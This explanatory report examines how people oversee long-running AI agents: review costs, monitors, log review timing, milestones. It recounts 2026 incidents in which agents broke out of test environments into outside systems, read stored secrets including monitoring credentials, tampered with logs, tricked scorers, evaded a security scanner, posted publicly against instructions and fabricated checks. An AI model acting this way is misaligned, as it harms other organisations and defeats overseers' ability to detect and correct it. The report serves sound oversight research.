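Two objections seem stronger than Mitchell and colleagues allow. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts and asks for authorisation, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. This explains why adapting is harder, but not why it would fail. The second is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree in part, but argue that explanations rely on the same abilities that using agents wears down. The results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that tools can help a lot, since unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the worst prompt and the best. But the volunteers spent about 20 minutes on the task, so the study can't show whether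 the benefit would last for months.

An employer could find out whether its own staff catch dangerous actions by repeating the planted-command test on them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and giving people who miss them a break, different work or more training. They also suggest checking whether review time shrinks while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Staff who expected that might learn to spot the planted errors without checking the rest more carefully.

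## What does it cost to review long work once it is finished?

A person can take many times longer to read an agent's finished work than the agent took to produce it. People read at about the same speed whoever wrote the text, so review time grows with the amount of output, while faster models and more agents working at once keep cutting the time it takes to write. Most organisations read only some of the work and rely on automatic tests and other AI models to check the rest.

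### Eleven days to write, eight months to read

Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) puts the original at 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to rewrite it. About 50 automated workflows did it in 11 days, with agents writing up to 1,300 lines a minute.

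At an assumed 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 1,340 hours to read 535,496 lines, or nearly eight months of 40-hour weeks. At 1,000 lines an hour, the job would still take about 535 hours, or three months. Reviewing the whole port would take longer at either speed, because it added more than a million lines.

If four engineers had spent a year writing the code, they would have worked about 8,000 hours, and 1,340 hours of review would have added about a sixth. Because agents wrote the code, reading all of it would have been by far the largest piece of human work in the project.

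Sumner used checks that took less work. Before the agents wrote any code, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and he read the resulting guide himself. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. During the port, two more instances of Claude checked every change. They saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. One of them caught code that compiled cleanly but would have released the same piece of memory twice.

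Rust's compiler was another check, since it rejects many kinds of memory error. None of the first version compiled, and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took around 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* The agents' code also had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million checks and works on either version because it is written in TypeScript. Sumner watched the agents' output for most of the 11 days. When he found a problem, he had Claude change the procedure that caused it instead of fixing the code by hand.

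In July, Willison found that Claude Code already included the Rust version, which was therefore apparently running on millions of devices. That is good evidence that it broadly works. But a port is unusually easy to check, because the old program defines the right behaviour and the tests existed before the agents started. Sumner also knew the code well because he wrote the first version. A team that asks an agent for a new feature has no old version to compare it with, and may have no tests that the agent didn't write.

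### How one company kept up with twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary development work at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, with data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before accepting, or "merging", it. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

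| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer therefore reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The company's total pull requests rose further, to 3.1 times the early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

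The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month. Most of the extra pull requests were approved without any comment, and the number of such approvals about doubled. Inc. Russia's account of Anthropic's study of its own staff described a similar limit, with human attention as the main constraint.

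The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the AI cost of each pull request rose more than tenfold, to about $19. That would still buy only a few minutes of an engineer's time. The human labour needed to write a change fell sharply, without a similar fall in the labour needed to read it.

After adjusting for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), however, found that on the public code site GitHub, agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, possibly because they were narrower in scope.

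A fast merge may also mean that nobody read the change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, although maintainers can read a change without leaving a record. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied public code from 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific users probably caused it. The most automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, had a review rate below 30%, but their rate was only about half in early 2024, before they had agents.

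### What flat revert rates don't prove

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, known as reverts, declined slightly. They call the merge rate "essentially flat", which is a little generous. The share that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%, and there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so about five times as many changes went unmerged. They treat the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but the figures are much weaker evidence that review still catches what it used to.

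Teams revert a change only after somebody notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. If people read less code, they may notice faults later, and the revert rate can stay low in the meantime. Teams can also repair a bad change with another change, which is now quick to produce. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They had no issue-tracker records, so they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

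In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature. But two weeks is short, the fix could concern something else, and another person might have fixed a bug the change caused. These measures also wouldn't show whether the code had become harder for the company's engineers to understand.

### What the finished result leaves out

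A reviewer of finished work sees what the agent kept. The abandoned attempts and the reasons for abandoning them can matter more than the result, but they are recorded only in the log, if at all.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors graded the agent's versions as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

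The agents handled all the engineering, and the researchers found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results, but the agents made poor choices. One planned to spend 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small tests on data they had made up or picked by hand. One of the graders, David Africa, thought the results clearly came from choices made after the fact, and said the writing was hedged "often to the point of obscuring what was actually done and found".

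Reviewing this work took experts days, which is one reason the study covers only two papers. The graders had also spent months on the same questions, so they knew which experiments were missing. Someone who delegates a question because they have no time to study it can't review the answer in the same way. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches, but neither paper was a borderline case.

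AI review helped somewhat. A separate instance of the model, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human graders. But it listed the serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

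In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the first error that led to the failure came, at the median, 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared after a further 67% of the run. A reviewer who starts from the final answer therefore has to work back through most of the record to find the cause. By the time the symptom appears, the agent has also built most of its work on the mistake, which is the main argument for inspecting intermediate results.

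The record often contained what a reviewer would have needed to catch the error. In 68 of the 95 runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified, which is what anyone reading only the answer would have seen. A quarter of the errors were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup or check that the agent never did.

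In 25 of 58 runs in one part of the collection, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

The content-filter count came from a simple text search, but the other findings rest on an AI model's reading of the runs, with no check of how far human readers would agree. All the runs failed, so it isn't known how often successful runs also contain ignored warnings. The evidence for the early start is stronger, because Wang and colleagues cite a separate study of 1,794 coding-agent runs that found the same pattern.

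Tests can also hide an agent's choices. Suppose a shop wants to accept returns within 30 days of purchase, but the agent writes code that counts from delivery. If the agent also writes the test, the test will probably count from delivery too, and so it will pass. A reviewer who sees only the passing test learns that the code does what the agent intended, but not that it counts from the wrong date.

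### Pointing the reviewer to the decisions that matter

Nobody can read everything, so one option is to have a second AI model pick out the decisions that a person should verify. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a system in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* Ordinary software first breaks the agent's record into small pieces, such as a paragraph of a reply or a tool call with its result. It groups the pieces by what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it answered, then links related groups. The second model reads the result and picks out decisions. For each one, it explains the likely effect and cites the original passages, which a reviewer can open to check the explanation.

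The researchers tested eight models as monitors on three sets of 100 cases:

- In the first, they deleted requirements from a software project's documentation. The monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the documentation no longer covered.
- In the second, they made five changes to what each project did, all of which left its existing tests passing. The monitor had to find the changes.
- The third used real coding sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent decided. The monitor saw the record up to the objection and had to name the decision.

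Organising the record helped most models on most measures, but the best score for naming the right decision in the real sessions was still about 0.52 out of 1. Models did worse on long records. When reading the raw record, three of the models cited a relevant piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. Organising the record raised the figure for the longest third to 53%.

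Every case in that test contained something to find. A monitor in ordinary use also has to recognise when there is nothing to find, so the researchers ran three models on 50 real sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without one.

| Monitor, using the method | Flagged when it should have | Flagged when it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
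| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

If one session in ten contained a decision that needed a person, GLM-5.3 would flag about 20 of every 100 sessions. Five of those flags would be right, and it would miss five other sessions that needed attention. Luna would miss fewer than one but flag 85, which would save the reviewer very little reading.

In the real sessions, whenever one of these three monitors failed to name the right decision, it had already read about the relevant events but hadn't identified them as important. Better searching therefore wouldn't fix most of the misses.

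The method can still find things that a final report leaves out. In one demonstration, OpenAI's coding agent Codex chose among versions of a program that sorts data into categories. Without the method, it picked a version that scored 3.3 percentage points better than the starting point. With the method, it traced the source of the added training data, found that 8 of the 80 examples came from the data used for scoring, reported this, and kept the original version. The researchers ran each of their five demonstrations only once with the method and once without it, on tasks they had built around known problems, so the results show what the method can do but not how often it would do so.

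When a machine chooses what the reviewer sees, nobody checks the rest. A list of five decisions looks the same whether the monitor found everything or missed the worst one. The citations let a reviewer check what is on the list, but they don't reveal what the monitor left out or what the agent's record never captured. The monitor may also miss the same problems as the agent, particularly if both are the same model, as they were in the Bun port. Running the monitor in a separate session keeps the agent's reasoning from influencing it, but the two still have the same training.

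The real sessions in the benchmark also contain only decisions that a user noticed and objected to. It is unknown how well the monitors find decisions that users overlook, which are the ones reviewers most need help finding.

A reviewer can estimate how often the monitor misses serious problems by reading a random sample of the work it did not flag. If the reviewer reads 300 of these items and finds no serious problems, the rate of serious problems in the rest is probably below 1%. At 15 minutes an item, that takes 75 hours, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the reviewer recognises problems.

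## When is reading the logs afterwards enough?

Reading an agent's log afterwards is enough when somebody can find the problem and deal with it before the harm becomes permanent. That is often possible when an agent works on private files, but usually not when it sends messages. It was also not enough in several incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, when the companies took between nine days and more than three months to notice that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

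### Who waits, and what a reviewer can still stop

With synchronous approval, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. Because the action hasn't happened yet, a refusal prevents the harm completely. However, the person often sees a single action without the steps that led to it, and the agent is idle until they answer, which may not be until morning if it asks at 11 p.m.

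With asynchronous review, the software records each action while the agent keeps working. A reviewer who reads the log later can see each action alongside what came before and after it. For example, copying a customer file looks harmless until the next line shows that the agent uploaded it somewhere. By then, the reviewer can prevent only later actions and has to repair any damage already done, if it can still be repaired.

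| | Synchronous approval | Asynchronous review |
|---|---|---|
| Who waits | The agent | Nobody, but any harm goes on until someone reads the log |
| What the reviewer can see | The proposed action, sometimes with earlier steps | The whole sequence and its results, if the log is complete |
| What the reviewer can stop | The action itself | Later actions only |
| Main cost | Interruptions and idle agents | Reading time, and harm done before the reading |

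The table flatters approval a little, because people who approve actions one at a time let many dangerous ones through.

### Three mistakes and their deadlines

Later reading suffices under this condition:

D + R < H

D is the detection delay, R is the time people need to respond after noticing the error, and H is the time from the action until the harm can't be undone. Someone who reads the log every morning at nine has an average detection delay of 12 hours and a maximum of 24, and the maximum is safer to plan with. If the reader sees the right line but doesn't recognise the error, the delay keeps growing.

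A bad edit on a private branch is the easy case, because a branch is a separate copy of the code that affects nobody else until someone merges it into the main version. Suppose an agent deletes a function at 11 p.m., and the programmer finds the deletion at 9 a.m. and restores the function in ten minutes. D + R is 10 hours and 10 minutes, and H lasts until the merge, which the programmer controls. But if a program merges finished branches automatically at midnight, H is only one hour, and finding the deletion at 9 a.m. is too late.

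When a credential such as a password or access key leaks, H lasts until a stranger uses it, and the owner can't predict when that will happen. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents found a leaked login for another company's service in a public archive at 18:14 UTC on 9 July and first used it at 18:59. The owner would have had 45 minutes from the discovery to notice the leak and cancel the login. Cancelling it the next morning would have prevented further use, but not whatever the agents had done overnight. Other leaked credentials may go unused for months, so this example shows only how short H can be.

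For a sent message, H is close to zero. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. It also posted them on GitHub, following the rules of the public contest it was working on. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. A person could have prevented this only by checking before the model posted.

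Lengthening H is sometimes an alternative to shortening D. If an email program holds an agent's outgoing messages for an hour, a person who reads the queue every half hour can still stop them while the agent keeps working. This doesn't help when the message is urgent or when the agent has another way to send it.

### How long the companies took in 2026

| Incident | When the agents acted | When the company knew | Detection delay |
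|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | nine days from the start |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | by 12 August | almost eight weeks |
| Anthropic, security tests | April onwards | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |

All three began in tests or evaluations, where the agents lacked some or all of the safeguards on the companies' public products.

OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working in a closed environment when they got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they got in on 11 July and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder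 had reached its data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored, and the two companies matched their records.

The victim detected the attack about a week before the operator did. But even two days was too long to prevent permanent harm, because the agents had already downloaded four private collections of code. Although Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, it had no way to undo the copying.

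Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene, and the technical report gives the dates. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to one of the tests. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, a second alert led OpenAI to discover that agents had taken control of a shared service. OpenAI took the service offline, applied fixes, and resumed security tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders didn't grasp at the time how significant it was that the agents were communicating with one another.

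In June, the detection delay was short enough, but there was no response. R has to include the time people take to decide that something is seriously wrong, which can be the longest part.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to discover what was happening shows how much agents can do during R. It came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned agents inside OpenAI's network. At 14:43 those agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys to internal systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. If staff had met both limits that day, they would have paused the activity by about 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the secrets.

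Stopping everything took even longer. OpenAI recorded all work with the models in that family as shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

In the Medicare case, most of the delay came before anybody looked. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance, early on 19 June Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the rest from government emails. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September.

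That makes 88 days. About 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. The agency then took five to read the message, confirm the weakness and act. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it was better to notify people even with partial information.

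Reading the logs afterwards could not have stopped the agent from seeing non-public statistics and internal file names during the breach, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. But anyone else who found the weakness in the portal could have used it until the agency closed the portal. Reading the logs sooner would have cut that period from 88 days to perhaps one or two.

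Anthropic took until July to find three security incidents almost entirely because it had not looked for them earlier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models had to break into fictional companies. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest records had been available since April. Anthropic began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had identified all three incidents by the next day.

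Reading the logs daily would have been too slow for one of the three cases. A model published a malicious software package on a public site. The package ran on 15 real systems and was available for about an hour, until the site's security software removed it.

Approving every action would not have been a practical alternative. Dubach counts 17,613 actions in the Hugging Face campaign. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16 seconds to judge a short prompt. At that rate, one person would have needed 78 hours, or nearly two working weeks, to review every action. Requiring approval only for contact with outside systems would have meant far fewer approval requests. It might have stopped Anthropic's models, which used an internet connection that somebody had left open. OpenAI's agents found ways around the network controls, so they might have bypassed an approval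 step too.

### Sampling, alerts and pauses

Reading a small random sample of logs finds common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. A random 1% sample, about 1,400 runs, would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to sample about 55,000 runs, or 39%. It found the incidents because it searched every run in which the model could have got online for evidence that it had. Choosing logs by the harm an agent could do is much more efficient than choosing at random, as long as someone has thought of the relevant kind of harm.

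In March, OpenAI described a system in which an AI model reviews the sessions of the company's internal coding agents and alerts staff to problems. According to IT Brief Australia, the review comes within 30 minutes of a session's end, so an error can go undetected for longer in a longer session. In a five-minute session, the alert would come at most 35 minutes after the error. If an agent runs from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and goes wrong at 11 p.m., the alert could come as late as 5:30 a.m., six and a half hours after the error.

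Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions and never raised its highest alert for a real session. Severe misbehaviour may be very rare in ordinary coding, or the monitor may have missed some. OpenAI would need to plant known cases of misbehaviour to tell these explanations apart. AI News reports that the company eventually wants the monitor to judge actions before they run, which would make it an automatic form of synchronous approval.

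OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on coding agents rather than research tests, where the July attack began. The company has since extended the monitoring and says the current version would have paged its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident closely. Staff had received two alerts and let the tests continue, so the new expectation that they pause when in doubt may matter as much as the better monitor.

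A monitor that can pause the agent removes most of R. OpenAI built one after its long-running model got past a security scanner through steps that each looked acceptable but together achieved something nobody would have approved. The monitor checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is evading a restriction. When it finds one, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to resume. The agent waits only when something looks wrong, and the user can review the whole session later without the paused agent making things worse in the meantime.

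The drawback is false alarms, though OpenAI says that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since. OpenAI tested the system by rerunning a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity, but it published no catch rate. The comparison is also less exact because the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in a rerun.

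Some of the misses are more worrying than the label suggests. In one, the model ran a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on that machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. In another, it tried to access other employees' machines. These actions may well have been minor in a research environment, but they could do more damage where another user runs the agent.

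### Whether anyone reads the logs

People mostly read logs after something has gone wrong. Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own systems, which led OpenAI to recognise its agents' part in it. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic's review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found the Australian breaches through the reviews that followed the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the other records might have gone unread for much longer.

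The affected organisations weren't reading closely either, and neither of the two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. That email went to an inbox that staff were supposed to check daily, but they took almost 36 hours to see it.

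There is also far too much for people to read on their own. The week before Kwon testified, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of records with help from AI models, using around 7,000 specialised chips at a cost of over $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. Hugging Face also used AI agents to go through its log of more than 17,000 events, according to SecurityBrief UK. People do the difficult part. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI over a total of six days to understand what about 1,200 agents had done in one week.

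A log can also be incomplete. *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a TechRadar opinion article by a technology chief at the network company Extreme Networks, describes an invented case in which an agent repairs a network at 4 a.m. The person who checks the log in the morning sees that the network works and moves on. The log doesn't show three broader changes the agent made along the way. Extreme Networks has an interest in the subject, but a reviewer still can't find an action that the software didn't record.

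Agents may also interfere with the logs. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the Hugging Face investigation, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as they attempted to trick the program that scored their tests. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An organisation that relies on reading logs afterwards therefore needs to keep them where the agent can't change them.

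## Can long tasks be divided into milestones a person can review?

Many long tasks can be divided into milestones if someone can specify in advance what each intermediate result has to show. It is less certain that people catch more mistakes this way. The most encouraging figure concerns plans rather than finished work. In a ten-day agent project at Salesforce, AI models did most of the reviewing.

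### What makes a milestone reviewable

A person can properly review a milestone if the criterion for accepting it is set in advance, it is small enough to inspect, and rejecting it leaves the earlier work intact.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking the Residual* that each stage of a long task needs an acceptance condition, such as passing a set of tests, rather than an arbitrary number of turns or tool calls. A rule like "stop after 50 commands" lets a person look at the work but gives them no standard to judge it by. If they choose a standard after seeing the result, they can easily pick one it happens to meet.

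For software, a reasonable milestone is probably a few hundred lines of code. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, divided the history of seven open-source projects into milestones, each a coherent piece of functionality with its own tests. They found single commits too small, since many only fix a typo, and whole releases too large. Their milestones average 570 lines, which would take about an hour and a half to read at 400 lines an hour.

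The order of the work determines whether a rejection is harmless. In one test task from *AgentRewind* (2026), a study of how agents can recover from mistakes, an agent must remove login credentials accidentally saved in a code repository's history and restore some work to a branch. If it removes the credentials first, it permanently destroys that work. A milestone after the restoration would let a person confirm that the work was safe before the agent rewrote the history.

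Peng and colleagues show why it is useful for reviewers to be able to reject work. An agent that completes each of four repairs 80% of the time will complete all four only about 41% of the time, if the failures are independent. If a reviewer catches every failed repair and the agent gets one more try at it, each repair succeeds 96% of the time and all four succeed 85% of the time. If the reviewer catches only half of the failures, all four succeed 60% of the time.

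### Dividing a database migration

Peng and colleagues give the example of a migration that changes a database's structure, then the code that stores data in it, then the interface other programs use, and finally those programs. Each stage builds on the one before. Suppose a shop gives an agent a job like this, moving its customer and order records to a new database over several days. The shop could set these milestones:

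| Milestone | Criterion fixed beforehand | What the person inspects | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Every old field has a destination or a written reason for dropping it | The dropped and merged fields | The agent revises a document; no data has moved |
| Trial copy of 1% of records | Counts and order totals match | All mismatches, and 50 customers chosen at random | The agent deletes the trial copy |
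| Full copy, with the old database still in use | Counts and totals match for every record | The same, on a new random sample | The agent deletes the copy; the mapping stands |
| Shop software running on the copy | It gives the same answers as the old system to a recorded day of requests | The answers that differ | The agent changes the code; the data stands |
| Readiness to switch | The agent has rehearsed switching back within 15 minutes | The log of the rehearsal | The shop stays on the old database |

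The person reviewing a database migration inspects the differences and a sample of the records instead of reading millions of them. Deleting the old database needs separate approval later, because rejecting the work after the deletion would not restore the database.

The shop would also want to know if the agent had skipped a stage. The tasks in *AgentRewind* guard against this by requiring later results to quote values that earlier stages produced while running, such as counts or identifiers. If the report on the full copy had to include the number of mismatches from the trial, an agent that had never run the trial would not have that number. It could still invent one, so the person or a program would have to compare the reported number with the trial's own record.

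### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible because a plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, arrives before the agent has done the work, and is easy to change. A permission request usually shows one technical step and interrupts whatever else the person is doing.

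The figures don't show that people supervise plans better, though, because a rejection isn't necessarily a caught mistake. A programmer may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, and Anthropic doesn't report people's reasons. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed changing, perfect reviewers would produce the same figures. People also often choose plan mode because they want to discuss the approach, so they may be more attentive to begin with.

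The rejection rates are per decision, and a session has far more commands than plans. With one plan and 50 permission requests, a person would on average reject 0.39 plans and 1.5 requests.

A person can also approve a good plan and still receive bad work, so the 39% is better evidence for the mapping stage of the shop's migration than for the later stages. Anthropic could test the difference in scrutiny directly by planting serious flaws in plans, as it did with dangerous commands, and counting how many people noticed.

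### Dividing the question as well as the work

The idea of dividing a task so that a person can judge it is older than today's agents. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. People may judge such a question badly, and there is no known correct answer to check against. But they can divide it into smaller questions, such as what risks each design carries, and have copies of an AI model answer them. The combined answer should be better than the model's unaided one, so it can serve as a training target. The process can then be repeated with the improved model. The division doesn't have to be efficient, as long as the smaller answers help at all.

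The research non-profit Ought tested a related idea with people. Its *Factored Cognition* describes breaking a difficult task into many small, "mostly independent" ones. According to Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), its software gave each participant a time budget, part of which they could pass on to subquestions, and limited how many characters could go in or out. In another experiment, Ought used the approach on programming puzzles. The aim was to supervise the reasoning directly instead of only the final result. Milestones are a compromise, because the person judges some intermediate results but not every step.

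Recent experiments suggest that dividing a question helps people only if the parts preserve what they need to judge. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a model split each question into about nine parts and send people the ones it was unsure of. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that needed a search, but it did not rise on three sets of questions about detecting deception. For those, the model had divided up the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, so nobody was asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The results cover only 122 questions in eight sets, so the figures for each set are rough.

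*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger follow-up with 416 raters, in which the model explained how each part related to the judgement. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on questions that the model got wrong by itself, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Raters also recognised fewer unsafe plans (84.9%, down from 89.7%). The researchers don't claim that the assistance caused these differences, but in one set of questions the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reading its answers.

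An agent that writes its own milestones and supplies the evidence for them could have the same effect on a reviewer. It seems safer for the reviewer to approve the criteria first and look at the result before reading the agent's verdict. Shi and colleagues suggest testing a similar approach, in which people give their own judgement before seeing the model's.

### Ten days with one visit a day

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce agent that reproduced a published result about training AI models. The result was that training on attempts recorded by an older version of the model collapses if that version is too far out of date, and that a mathematical correction prevents this. The agent worked for ten days at two model sizes, in five phases with checks between them, and found the same pattern as the original.

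The system has seven levels, from single tool calls that take seconds up to the overall goal, which takes a week. Each level has a short file summarising the level below. An AI session in the middle, called the "driver", starts up, reads the files, decides what to do next, records the new state and stops. It did this 211 times during the project. Other sessions do the detailed work, and if a piece of work fails review twice, a more capable model takes over.

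Every experiment has a card that states its hypothesis, success criteria, computing limit and early stopping rule. The driver applies the stopping rule each time it wakes, which leaves it less room to justify continuing a failing experiment. Before expensive runs and before claiming a result, a new AI session with no history of the conversation checks the plan and evidence for faults. The 30 adversarial reviews produced seven critical findings. One review found that a planned stopping rule would have compared a method with its rival during a temporary dip in the rival's performance.

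| Check | Who performed it |
|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Person |
| Reading reports | Person, once a day |
| Answering 25 escalated questions and making nine reserved decisions | Person |
| Applying the stopping rules on about 40 experiments | AI driver |
| 30 adversarial reviews | Separate AI sessions |
| Reviewing the work of 438 worker sessions | Mostly more capable AI models |

The project therefore had milestones with criteria fixed beforehand, but the person was not their main reviewer. The nine reserved decisions may have included moving from one phase to the next, though the paper doesn't list them. It also doesn't report how long the person spent each day or how often their answers changed the work. OpenAI describes a similar division among its own researchers, who still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

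The person could have judged all five phases. If they visited once a day and phases ended at random times, the agent would have waited 12 hours on average after each phase, or two and a half days in total. It could have done other work for some of that time.

Nijkamp and colleagues call the project an existence proof rather than a benchmark because it was a single deployment. They didn't run it without the adversarial reviews for comparison, and nobody measured what the reviewers missed. Reproducing a published result is also easier to check than new research, because the answer is already known.

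### Where milestones fall short

A project can go wrong even when every milestone looks finished. In tests by Deng and colleagues, agents scored over 80% when they started each milestone from the original developers' correct code, but at most 38% when they had to build on their own earlier work. They kept adding new features successfully but also kept breaking old ones, and the damage accumulated. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

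The same result also supports reviewing milestones. In the test, nobody rejected a faulty milestone before the agent moved on. Starting from correct code roughly simulates having a reviewer who found and repaired every earlier error. Real reviewers will miss some errors, so the benefit would be smaller than the gap between the two scores. Each milestone's criterion should therefore also require that everything accepted earlier still works, and the last milestone should test all the work together.

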